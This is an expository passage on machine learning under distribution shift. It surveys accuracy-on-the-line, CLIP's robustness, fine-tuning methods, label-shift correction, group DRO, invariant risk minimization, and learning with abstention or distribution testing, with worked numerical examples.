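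## Alternatives that rely on broader training data or a few target labels

CLIP did well on Office-Home because it was trained on a very wide range of images before anyone chose a source or a target. Such a model might be more robust to shift, or it might just be more accurate everywhere. To tell which, researchers need to know what target accuracy to expect from a given source accuracy.

### Accuracy on the line

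Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on source and target test sets. For many shifts, the models fell close to a straight line after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal, the line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})+b.$$

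With $a=0.7$ and $b=0$, for example, the line gives these accuracies in per cent:

| Source accuracy | Expected target accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80 | 72.2 |
| 90 | 81.5 |
| 95 | 87.5 |
| 99 | 94.8 |

Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020, is how far a model's target accuracy lies above this line. A model with 90% source accuracy and 86% target accuracy has an effective robustness of 4.5 points, because the line predicts 81.5%. A model with 95% source accuracy and 87.5% target accuracy is more accurate on the target, but its effective robustness is zero because the line already predicts 87.5%.

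The linear fit was often very close. For CIFAR-10 and a newer test set built the same way, $R^2$ was 0.997 across 1,060 models. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel methods fell on the same line as deep networks, and training longer or on more source data moved models along that line. The fit was also close for satellite images from later years, with an $R^2$ of 0.984.

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 has source accuracy $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/\sigma)$. In the target, the mean becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. The target accuracy is therefore

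$$\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma}+\frac{\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}\right).$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any $\theta$ chosen without knowledge of that direction, so the second term is close to zero, leaving a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Pretraining on other data can raise a model above this line if those data contain information about $\Delta$.

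On shifts like these, raising source accuracy reliably raises target accuracy and requires no target data, but it closes the gap slowly. In the table, going from 90% to 95% source accuracy halves the source error but reduces the target error by only a third.

Some shifts don't produce a linear relationship between source and target accuracy. On the hospital slides from WILDS, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50% to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The relationship was also weak for many of the census and traffic predictions where $P(y\mid x)$ had changed.

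A user without target labels can't plot target accuracy, but can measure how often pairs of models agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when source and target agreement also follow a line, it has about the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of source inputs and 72.2% of target inputs, and another pair on 90% and 81.5%. These points are on the line above, so a model with 95% source accuracy should reach about 87.5% on the target. The estimate fails if the models make the same mistakes. For example, several classifiers that use the aligned features from the example with reversed labels could agree on every target input and all be wrong.

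### When the line is a poor test

A model can be accurate on its source data by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that may not hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network trained to find collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition, and the network learned to detect the tube.

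Suppose a network that uses only the lungs is right on 85% of patients everywhere, while one that also uses the tube is right on 92% at its own hospital. At a second hospital that also X-rays most patients after treatment, the second network might reach 90% and still outperform the first. Among untreated patients, it might reach only 70%. Testing on the second hospital's images would miss this problem, even though they come from a new distribution, because the tube is still a good clue there.

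In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, they show, models no longer display "accuracy on the line", the strong correlation between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on the shifted one. Most of the datasets they audited still show this pattern. They recommend building better tests from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the spurious correlation.

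This objection weakens one reading of the DomainBed results, since ordinary training may have done well there partly because using spurious features didn't lower its accuracy under those shifts. But the objection isn't evidence that alignment would do better on harder tests. CORAL and DANN also did worse than ordinary training on the hospital slides, which don't show the linear trend between source and target accuracy.

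Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard target sets for subsets on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the target data. According to MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that improved overall got worse for patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. Because the method searches for such subsets, it shows that they exist but not how often they will occur in deployment.

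Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation between source and target accuracy negative.

### What broad training data adds

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. It can classify an image by comparing it with a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", without training on the task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

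| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, same procedure) | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and backgrounds) | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen for their difficulty) | 2.7 | 77.1 |

These gains are far larger than any that matching achieved on natural shifts. The last row exaggerates the difference, because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a similar ResNet had misclassified. The advantage also varies with the dataset. When Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on CIFAR-10 and its newer version, the models were only slightly above the usual line.

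CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways that could explain its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five: the size of the training set, its distribution, language in training, language at test time, and the contrastive loss. To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs. Training on these images with captions gave about the same effective robustness as training on them with class labels. They concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

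Near-copies of the test images in CLIP's training data can't explain most of its advantage in generalization over ImageNet models. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's images are. Models trained on the remaining data lost little accuracy and still generalized far better than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

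But removing the sketches that most resemble the test sketches leaves many other sketches in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues used domain classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings. When they trained CLIP models on photographs alone, much of CLIP's advantage on renditions disappeared. They concluded that training on web-scale data largely creates an illusion of generalizing to new domains.

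The two results are compatible. CLIP doesn't need to have seen a nearly identical sketch of a clock, but it benefits greatly from having seen sketches. On these tests, broad data therefore helps mostly by including the target's kind of input in the training set, and it doesn't solve prediction on unfamiliar kinds of input. For the user this can be just as good. If the yard camera's manufacturer trains on day and night images from thousands of yards, a new schedule changes only how common each kind of image is, and a sufficiently accurate classifier needs no correction for that.

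This approach fails on domains that the training data doesn't cover. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) describe diversification as expanding the support of the training distribution, and warn that a new domain may still fall outside it. They note that large pretrained models lose accuracy in niche domains, and that models trained mainly on colour photographs may work poorly on thermal images. In *Preserving Clusters in Prompt Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Vuong, Phan and colleagues (2025) report that a CLIP model correctly classified 79.3% of the photographs in DomainNet but only 10.3% of the quick line drawings.

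Broad pretraining also makes benchmarks harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that pretrained weights can leak information about the test domain, even when researchers exclude that domain from their own training. A method may then appear to generalize to sketches when its pretrained network had already learned from them.

### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

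Users often fine-tune a pretrained model on labelled source data to improve its accuracy on their task, but this can make it less robust. Radford and colleagues found that fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features with ImageNet labels raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered average accuracy on the shifted test sets. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet models applied directly to CIFAR-10 departed from the usual line relating accuracy on the original and shifted test sets, while fine-tuned models returned to it. On the animal photographs from WILDS, however, fine-tuned models followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

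Fine-tuning can harm a model because it changes features only where the source has data. Suppose a model computes the score $v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$ and the correct score is $x_1+x_2$. Pretraining has already produced good features, with $b_1=b_2=1$, so the learner only needs to set the final weight $v$ to 1. The input $x_2$ is always 0 in the source, and $x_1$ is always 0 in the target.

If full fine-tuning starts from $v=0$ and takes very small steps, it ends with $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. Their product is 1, so every source score is correct. But $b_2$ never changed, so every target score is 0.79 times the correct value. If $v$ starts at −2, training ends with $v\approx-1.82$ and $b_1\approx-0.55$. The source scores are again correct, but every target score has the wrong sign.

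Linear probing avoids this by training only the final layer. In the example, it sets $v=1$, which is correct for both distributions. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on ten datasets. On average, full fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate than linear probing on the source but 7 points less accurate on the target.

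They then combined the methods, training the final layer before fine-tuning the whole network. Starting with a good final layer makes the remaining errors smaller, so fine-tuning changes the features less. The combination beat full fine-tuning by about 1 point on the source and 10 points on the target. It works only if pretraining has produced good features, since linear probing can't add information that the features lack.

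Another approach is to fine-tune the model and then move partway back. If $\theta_0$ contains the pretrained model's parameters and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, use

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

For a linear model, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. This is not guaranteed for a deep network, but fine-tuning starts at $\theta_0$ and often stays close enough for the averaged models to work well. The method improved accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 points over earlier approaches, and accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. It adds no computation at inference because the result is a single network.

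*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) gives an example of why averaging models can help. Two models with no features in common each choose among three classes by adding up the votes of two reliable features and three unreliable ones. After a shift, each unreliable feature votes for a random class with probability $p$ and for the correct class otherwise. With $p=0.9$ and ties broken at random, one model alone errs on 13.5% of inputs and the average of the two on 2.7%. Averaging helps because the reliable features all vote for the correct class, and usually too few of the unreliable ones agree on a wrong class to outvote them. The benefit shrinks if both models rely on the same misleading features.

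### Retraining the last layer

Linear probing works when the features are good and only the final layer is missing. A network that has learned a spurious correlation may also have good features and need only a new final layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background.

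Their method has three steps:

1. Train the whole network on the source in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Retrain that layer on a small labelled set in which every combination of bird and background is equally common.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on whichever combination the classifier handles worst. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognize blond hair, which is much rarer among the men in the training data than among the women.

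| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 |

The retrained layer can use only the information in the frozen features, so its success implies that the original network had already learned to recognize the birds and that its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Johansson and colleagues' experiment with missing digits suggested something similar, since retraining the label predictor on DANN's features restored most of the lost accuracy. In such cases, aligning features tries to fix a part of the network that already works.

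The networks in the first test had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so their features may have been unusually suitable. The small set needs labels for the background as well as the bird, so someone has to know which correlation is misleading, as in group-based training. If two hospitals' slides differ so much that the network never learned to recognize a tumour in slides from the second, no choice of last layer will help.

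### How much source data a few target labels can save

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) prove that, in the worst case, a modest labelled sample from the target does not reduce the amount of source data needed. Their motivating example is a diagnostic tool that learns from data-rich hospitals and must then work for rural patients.

The learner receives data from $k$ source domains, assuming that some classifier in the class has an error of at most $\alpha$ on all of them. Every classifier with an error of at most $\beta$ on every source is a plausible candidate. The learner's error on the target must be at most $\varepsilon$ higher than that of the candidate that performs worst there. If the sources provide little information about the target, that candidate may be very inaccurate, which would make the guarantee useless.

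Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of source examples needed in the worst case is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,k\left(d+\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

With $\alpha=\delta=0.05$, $\beta=0.1$ and $d=100$, this is about 206,000 examples for 50 hospitals and about 2 million for 500. If a candidate is allowed to fail on 10% of the hospitals, the number drops to about 41,000, regardless of how many hospitals there are.

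In the worst case, a labelled target sample lowers these requirements by at most a constant factor until its size approaches $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ that is about 10,300 examples, which is roughly enough to learn from the target alone, without source data. The same limit applies even when one of the candidates is perfect on the target, although the threshold can then be as low as about 1,000 examples.

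Last-layer retraining suggests that far fewer examples can be enough in practice than the theorem's formula gives. A last layer with 2,048 features has a VC dimension of 2,049, for which the formula gives about 205,000 examples at $\varepsilon=0.1$, while the Waterbirds validation set has about 1,200. The theorem assumes nothing about how the domains are related, whereas a pretrained network has usually learned features that many domains share.

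Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, study what happens when source and target share some of the mechanisms that produce the data. In their first example, three inputs $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are digits from 0 to 9, and the label is

$$Y=\begin{cases}X_1-X_2+U \pmod{10}&\text{in the source,}\\X_3-X_2+U \pmod{10}&\text{in the target.}\end{cases}$$

The noise $U$ is 0 with probability 0.91. The inputs have the same distribution in both domains, so a matching method has nothing to correct. Yet if the digits are independent and uniform, the source classifier correctly classifies only 10% of target examples.

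A model given the relevant inputs for each domain can learn subtraction from the source and apply it to $X_3$ and $X_2$ without any target data. If the model is given only the fact that the label depends on an ordered pair of inputs, there are six candidate pairs. The correct pair should predict about nine of ten labelled target examples correctly, while each of the others should predict only one or two. Ten labels are therefore nearly always enough to identify the correct pair. Learning the whole table of answers from the target would require examples covering 1,000 combinations of digits.

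The idea extends to combinations of mechanisms. A learner can assemble a program for the greatest common divisor from a source that demonstrates maximum, minimum and subtraction, although no part of the source computes it. With $n$ target labels, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's guarantee for fast adaptation covers programs of up to roughly $n^{1/3}$ steps. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labels would allow about 10 steps and 8,000 about 20. If the target's mechanism is entirely new, the learner needs as many target labels as it would without source data.

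These guarantees assume discrete variables and no hidden common causes, and X-ray data are far from meeting those assumptions. But they explain how a few target labels can be so valuable, because labels too few to train a new classifier can still be used to choose among a handful of good candidates obtained from the source data.

### Prompts and the return of alignment

Prompt learning can adapt CLIP even when the target has no labels. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with lists of numbers that training can adjust, while the network stays fixed. Domain adaptation methods usually learn some of these numbers for all domains together and others for each domain separately. They use CLIP's own predictions on the target as pseudo-labels.

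As in the comparison with COSMO, most of the accuracy on Office-Home came from CLIP itself. With a ResNet-50, Vuong and colleagues report average accuracies of 72.0% for CLIP without adaptation, 74.4% for their prompt method and 57.6% for DANN. On DomainNet, CLIP scored 50.5%, the best prompt method 56.2% and DANN 32.6%. DANN didn't start from CLIP here, so the gap doesn't show how alignment would affect CLIP's features.

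These methods often use alignment too, applying it to prompts as well as images. Vuong and colleagues tested a simple version in which source and target prompts share some of their parameters and train together. The target prompts did far worse on the target than the source prompts did. On clip art, for example, the target prompts reached 29.0% accuracy and the source prompts 57.2%. A more advanced alignment method, PGA, raised the target prompts to 52.8%, but the source prompts still did better, at 56.2%.

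Better pseudo-labels helped much more. Vuong and colleagues combined CLIP's predictions with those of the source prompts, weighting the sources differently for each image. They also tried matching distributions within the target by minimizing the Wasserstein distance between the class text features and the target image features. The table gives the target prompts' accuracy in per cent.

| Training of the target prompts | Art | Clip art | Product | Real world |
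|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's pseudo-labels | 47.6 | 29.0 | 53.5 | 63.5 |
| CLIP's pseudo-labels, with matching | 7.9 | 4.7 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| Improved pseudo-labels | 75.8 | 62.9 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| Improved pseudo-labels, with matching | 76.8 | 63.5 | 87.5 | 87.6 |

Matching added at most one point of accuracy once the pseudo-labels were good. With weaker pseudo-labels, it added 19 to 27 points on two domains but reduced accuracy to almost zero on the other two. Vuong and colleagues note that minimizing the distance alone can align the text for one class with images of another. Feature alignment can swap classes because of the same ambiguity. Their method also assumes that all classes are equally common in the target.

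*Unified Modality Separation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) returns to aligning source and target more directly. It splits CLIP's image features into a part related to language and a purely visual part, and uses a discriminator to align each part across domains. The reported gains of up to 9% don't show how much alignment contributed, because the system also weights the two parts' predictions for each image, and one version asks people to label the most uncertain target images.

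## Alternatives that correct one quantity, guard against the worst case or abstain

Reweighting needs a density ratio at every source input, and feature alignment needs two whole distributions to match. Other methods have much narrower goals, such as estimating the target's class shares or keeping accuracy acceptable in the worst of a few groups. Some do not classify inputs when the source data give too little information about them.

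### Estimating only the class shares

Under label shift, $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same, so a fixed classifier flags the same share of positives in the target as in the source. The same holds for negatives. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use this to estimate the target's class shares. For a predicted label $\hat y$,

$$P_T(\hat y)=\sum_y P_T(\hat y\mid y)\,P_T(y)=\sum_y P_S(\hat y\mid y)\,P_T(y).$$

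The learner can measure $P_S(\hat y\mid y)$ on held-out source examples and $P_T(\hat y)$ on unlabelled target inputs, which leaves only the class shares $P_T(y)$ unknown.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positives and 20% of negatives in the source, and 34% of all target inputs. If $\pi$ is the target's share of positives, then

$$0.34=0.9\,\pi+0.2\,(1-\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{0.34-0.20}{0.90-0.20}=0.2.$$

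If half of the source examples are positive, each positive example gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each negative example gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The learner then retrains with these weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve the same equation to correct class proportions before aligning features, but this method does not align features.

With $k$ classes, the learner estimates $k-1$ shares, however many pixels an image has. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but it has to respond differently to different classes. In the example, sampling error in the 34% is divided by 0.7, so 1,000 target inputs give a standard error of about 2 percentage points for $\pi$. If the classifier flagged 60% of positives and 50% of negatives, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about 16 points. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that also gets worse when the classifier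 separates the classes poorly, but doesn't depend on the input dimension.

They also tested a version of kernel mean matching that estimates the class weights from the inputs. On MNIST, as the sample grew, its error fell more slowly than that of the method that matches predictions. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples, so they could run it on at most about 8,000 examples and not at all on CIFAR-10. Both methods assume label shift, so in this comparison matching the inputs was harder than matching the predictions.

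### When the appearance of a class also changes

The equation fails if $P(x\mid y)$ changes. Suppose positives still make up 20% of the target, but a new scanner makes the classifier flag 40% of negatives instead of 20%. The classifier now flags 50% of all target inputs, and the equation puts the share of positives at 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Retraining with this estimate gives positives a weight of about 0.86 instead of 0.4, so the new classifier flags more negatives than it would with the correct weights.

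The predictions alone wouldn't reveal the mistake, because some value of $\pi$ fits any flagged share between 20% and 90%. Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that uses more of the input. It reweights the source by the estimated class weights, then measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between its features and the target's. If label shift holds, any remaining discrepancy should come only from sampling error. The check still compares distributions, but the learner only has to test whether they match rather than make them match.

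They recommend trying the correction early even when label shift doesn't strictly hold. RLSbench gives this some support. In that benchmark, correcting for class shares lowered performance by less than half a point when the shares hadn't changed, even though the classes often looked different in source and target.

The correction can still go badly wrong when a class contains groups that the source lacks. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, consider a version of Waterbirds whose source has no water birds on water. Suppose a classifier predicts "water bird" for 90% of water birds on land, 10% of water birds on water and 5% of land birds. If half of the target is water birds and 80% of those are on water, the classifier predicts "water bird" for 15.5% of the target. The label-shift equation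 then estimates the water-bird share at about 12%, when the true share is 50%.

Ying and colleagues assume that, for a given label and background, inputs look the same in source and target. That leaves only a few unknowns, the shares of each label-background combination, which they estimate by matching distributions. The background of every image must be known, including those in the target.

### Training for the worst group

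Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, needs no target data. It divides the source into groups $g$ with distributions $P_g$ and solves

$$\min_h\max_g\;E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

A mixture of groups can't have a higher average loss than its worst group, so minimizing the worst group's loss, as group DRO does, limits the loss on every mixture. The yard camera's classifier errs on 2% of day images and 12% of night images. Group DRO would instead select a classifier that errs on 5% of day images and 7% of night images. This raises the error on the source data from 4% to 5.4%, but no mix of day and night images can push the error above 7%.

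Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the objective in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* on Waterbirds, a dataset they built. Each combination of bird type and background is a group, and the smallest group, water birds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Regularization | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
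|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Strong L2 penalty and group adjustment | – | – | 93.7 | 90.5 |

With standard regularization, the networks fit every training image, including all 56 in the smallest group. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so minimizing the largest group loss changes little. On CelebA, minimizing the average loss and minimizing the largest group loss both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. The effect of importance weights fades in long training for the same reason.

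A strong penalty keeps the model from fitting the training data perfectly, so training has to favor some groups over others. Ordinary training then neglects the smallest group, because its 56 images hardly affect the average loss, but group DRO can't neglect it. Group adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, because accuracy tends to drop more between training and testing for small groups.

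Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with sampling all groups equally often, a form of reweighting. They tuned each method for worst-group accuracy on validation data. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
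|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Equal sampling achieved most of the worst-group gain on images but none of it on text.

Like last-layer retraining, group DRO requires someone to know which correlation is misleading, but it also needs a group label for every training example. Its guarantee covers only mixtures of the named groups. If the yard camera's owner points it at a street, the new images will not be a mixture of the day and night groups.

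### Invariance across several sources

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, tries to find misleading correlations by comparing several labelled sources. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation $g$ on which one classifier is the best choice in every source. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines it, a classifier $h$ on top of $g$ is invariant if

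$$h\in\arg\min_{h'}R_e(h'\circ g)\quad\text{for every source }e,$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in source $e$. Among the pairs $(g,h)$ that meet this condition, the method picks the one with the lowest total loss.

Feature alignment makes $P(g(x))$ the same everywhere. IRM lets $P(g(x))$ vary but requires the relation between $g(x)$ and the label to be the same everywhere. For example, suppose a diagnosis based on the lungs in an X-ray is right for 85% of patients at every hospital, while a diagnosis based on whether there is a chest tube is right for 95% at hospital A and 90% at hospital B. Half of the patients at each hospital have the disease, and half have a tube.

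Feature alignment does not penalize using the tube, because tubes are equally common at both hospitals. But a patient with a tube has the disease with probability 0.95 at A and 0.90 at B, so no single prediction based on the tube is best at both, and IRM rejects it. This requires a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. If the loss only counted errors, "tube means disease" would be the best rule at both hospitals. At a third hospital where the tube is right for only half of the patients, a classifier that uses the lungs is still 85% accurate, though at hospital A it is 10 points less accurate than one that uses the tube.

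If the tube had predicted the correct label for 95% of patients at both A and B, IRM would have kept it. The method therefore relies on sources in which the accuracy of such cues differs. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), IRM's main guarantee covers linear representations and classifiers, and requires sufficiently diverse sources. The exact optimization is also generally infeasible, so researchers approximate it. DomainBed compared IRM, group DRO and other alternatives with ordinary training, and none beat it by more than a point on average.

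The usual argument for invariance is that a feature that causes the label should keep its relation to the label when other things change, while a symptom or side effect may not. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical model of lung cancer risk that is moved from an observational study to a clinical trial. A causally constrained model made larger errors than an unconstrained one on the original distribution but smaller errors on the new one.

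Restricting models to causal features has worked less well on real data. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, compared models on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data from areas such as health, employment and education. Models that used all available features were more accurate than causal models, both in the original domain and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between domains. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) cites an earlier study by Hardt and Kim in which using only causal variables also lowered accuracy.

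These results are consistent with the argument about the chest tube, because a non-causal feature does harm only if its relation to the label changes enough. If the tube's accuracy fell from 95% to 88% at a new hospital, it would still predict the label more accurately than the lungs. Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that moderate changes like this are more common in such tables than reversals.

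### Refusing single inputs

All the methods so far must answer every target input, even one unlike anything in the source. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, the learner may refuse. It outputs a classifier $h$ and a selector that decides which inputs $h$ should answer. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, state two requirements that must hold with high probability:

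- The selector refuses at most a share $\varepsilon$ of source inputs.
- At most a share $\varepsilon$ of target inputs are both accepted and misclassified.

In this form of unsupervised domain adaptation, the source and target data follow the same labelling rule, which belongs to a known class of rules, but their input distributions may differ in any way.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, generalize Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm to sequences of decisions. For single inputs, their version works as follows:

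1. Find the rules in the class that fit all the source examples, and choose one as the base classifier.
2. Use the unlabelled target inputs to choose $K$ more of these rules as validators.
3. Classify an input only if every validator agrees with the base classifier.

Suppose the rules are thresholds and the source labels show only that the correct one lies between −1/2 and 1/2. With 0 as the base threshold and validators at −1/2 and 1/2, the learner refuses every input between the two validators. If the target is uniform on [−1, 1], the learner refuses half of the inputs and makes no errors on the rest.

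A few validators are enough even for a large class of rules. If $K$ validators and one competitor are drawn at random from the same distribution over fitting rules, each of the $K+1$ rules is equally likely to be the only one that disagrees with the base classifier on a given input, so the chance that it is the competitor is at most $1/(K+1)$. Goel and colleagues use a game-theoretic argument to prove that validators can be drawn so that this bound holds on average over the target sample against every fitting rule, including the correct one. With 19 validators, undetected errors therefore average at most 5% of the sample.

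Validators also cause more refusals on source data. If the base classifier and 19 validators together may refuse at most 5% of source examples, each can err on only 0.25% of them. For a class of one million rules, the formula for learning a rule then gives about 6,700 source examples, compared with about 340 when the rule can err on 5%.

PQ learning doesn't limit how much of the target the learner can refuse. If source and target don't overlap, it may refuse everything. But if no density ratio exceeds $B$, it refuses at most $B\varepsilon$ of the target, which is 4% for the yard camera with $\varepsilon=0.01$. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm also has to find the rule with the fewest errors on given data, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes of rules.

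### Accepting or rejecting the whole target

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning) in 2024. The learner either rejects the target sample as a whole or outputs a classifier with a target error of at most $\varepsilon$. It must accept the sample when source and target inputs have the same distribution.

This doesn't require the learner to match the distributions, or even to confirm that they match. Take the earlier example of 20 binary features, one of which equals the label, and write the two values as −1 and 1. Features $i$ and $j$ disagree with probability

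$$\Pr[x_i\ne x_j]=\frac{1-E[x_ix_j]}{2},$$

so 190 averages of products determine how often any two rules disagree. The learner finds a feature that fits the source labels, then rejects the target if any of these averages differs from its source value by more than 0.1. Otherwise the chosen feature's target error exceeds its source error by at most 0.05, apart from sampling error.

Suppose the source is uniform over all $2^{20}$ inputs, and the target is uniform over those with an even number of −1s. Half of the source's inputs never occur in the target, so the total variation distance is 1/2. Yet every product of up to 19 different features averages zero in both, so the learner correctly accepts.

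Averages of products of input coordinates are called moments, and their degree is the number of factors. Low-degree moments can also certify half-spaces, although these aren't polynomials. Let $f$ be the correct half-space, with labels −1 and 1. Suppose two polynomials of degree $\ell$ sandwich it, so that $p_-(x)\le f(x)\le p_+(x)$ at every input, and that $E_S[(p_+-p_-)^2]\le\varepsilon$. A simplified version of the algorithm is:

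1. Fit a polynomial $p$ of degree $\ell$ to the source labels by least squares.
2. Compute all moments up to degree $2\ell$ in the source and the target.
3. Reject the target if any moment differs by more than a small tolerance.
4. Otherwise, label each input by the sign of $p$.

If the moments match exactly, and leaving out sampling error,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_T&\le E_T[(p-f)^2]\\
&\le 2E_T[(p-p_-)^2]+2E_T[(p_+-p_-)^2]\\
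&=2E_S[(p-p_-)^2]+2E_S[(p_+-p_-)^2]\\
&\le 8\varepsilon+2\varepsilon=10\varepsilon.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because $p$ has the wrong sign only where it differs from $f$ by at least 1. The second holds because $f$ lies between $p_-$ and $p_+$. Both averages in that line are of polynomials of degree at most $2\ell$, so they depend only on the matched moments and are the same in the source. The last line holds because $p$ fits the source labels at least as well as $p_-$ does, so both lie within a mean squared distance of $\varepsilon$ from $f$. The learner never has to compute a discrepancy, which is intractable for half-spaces in general.

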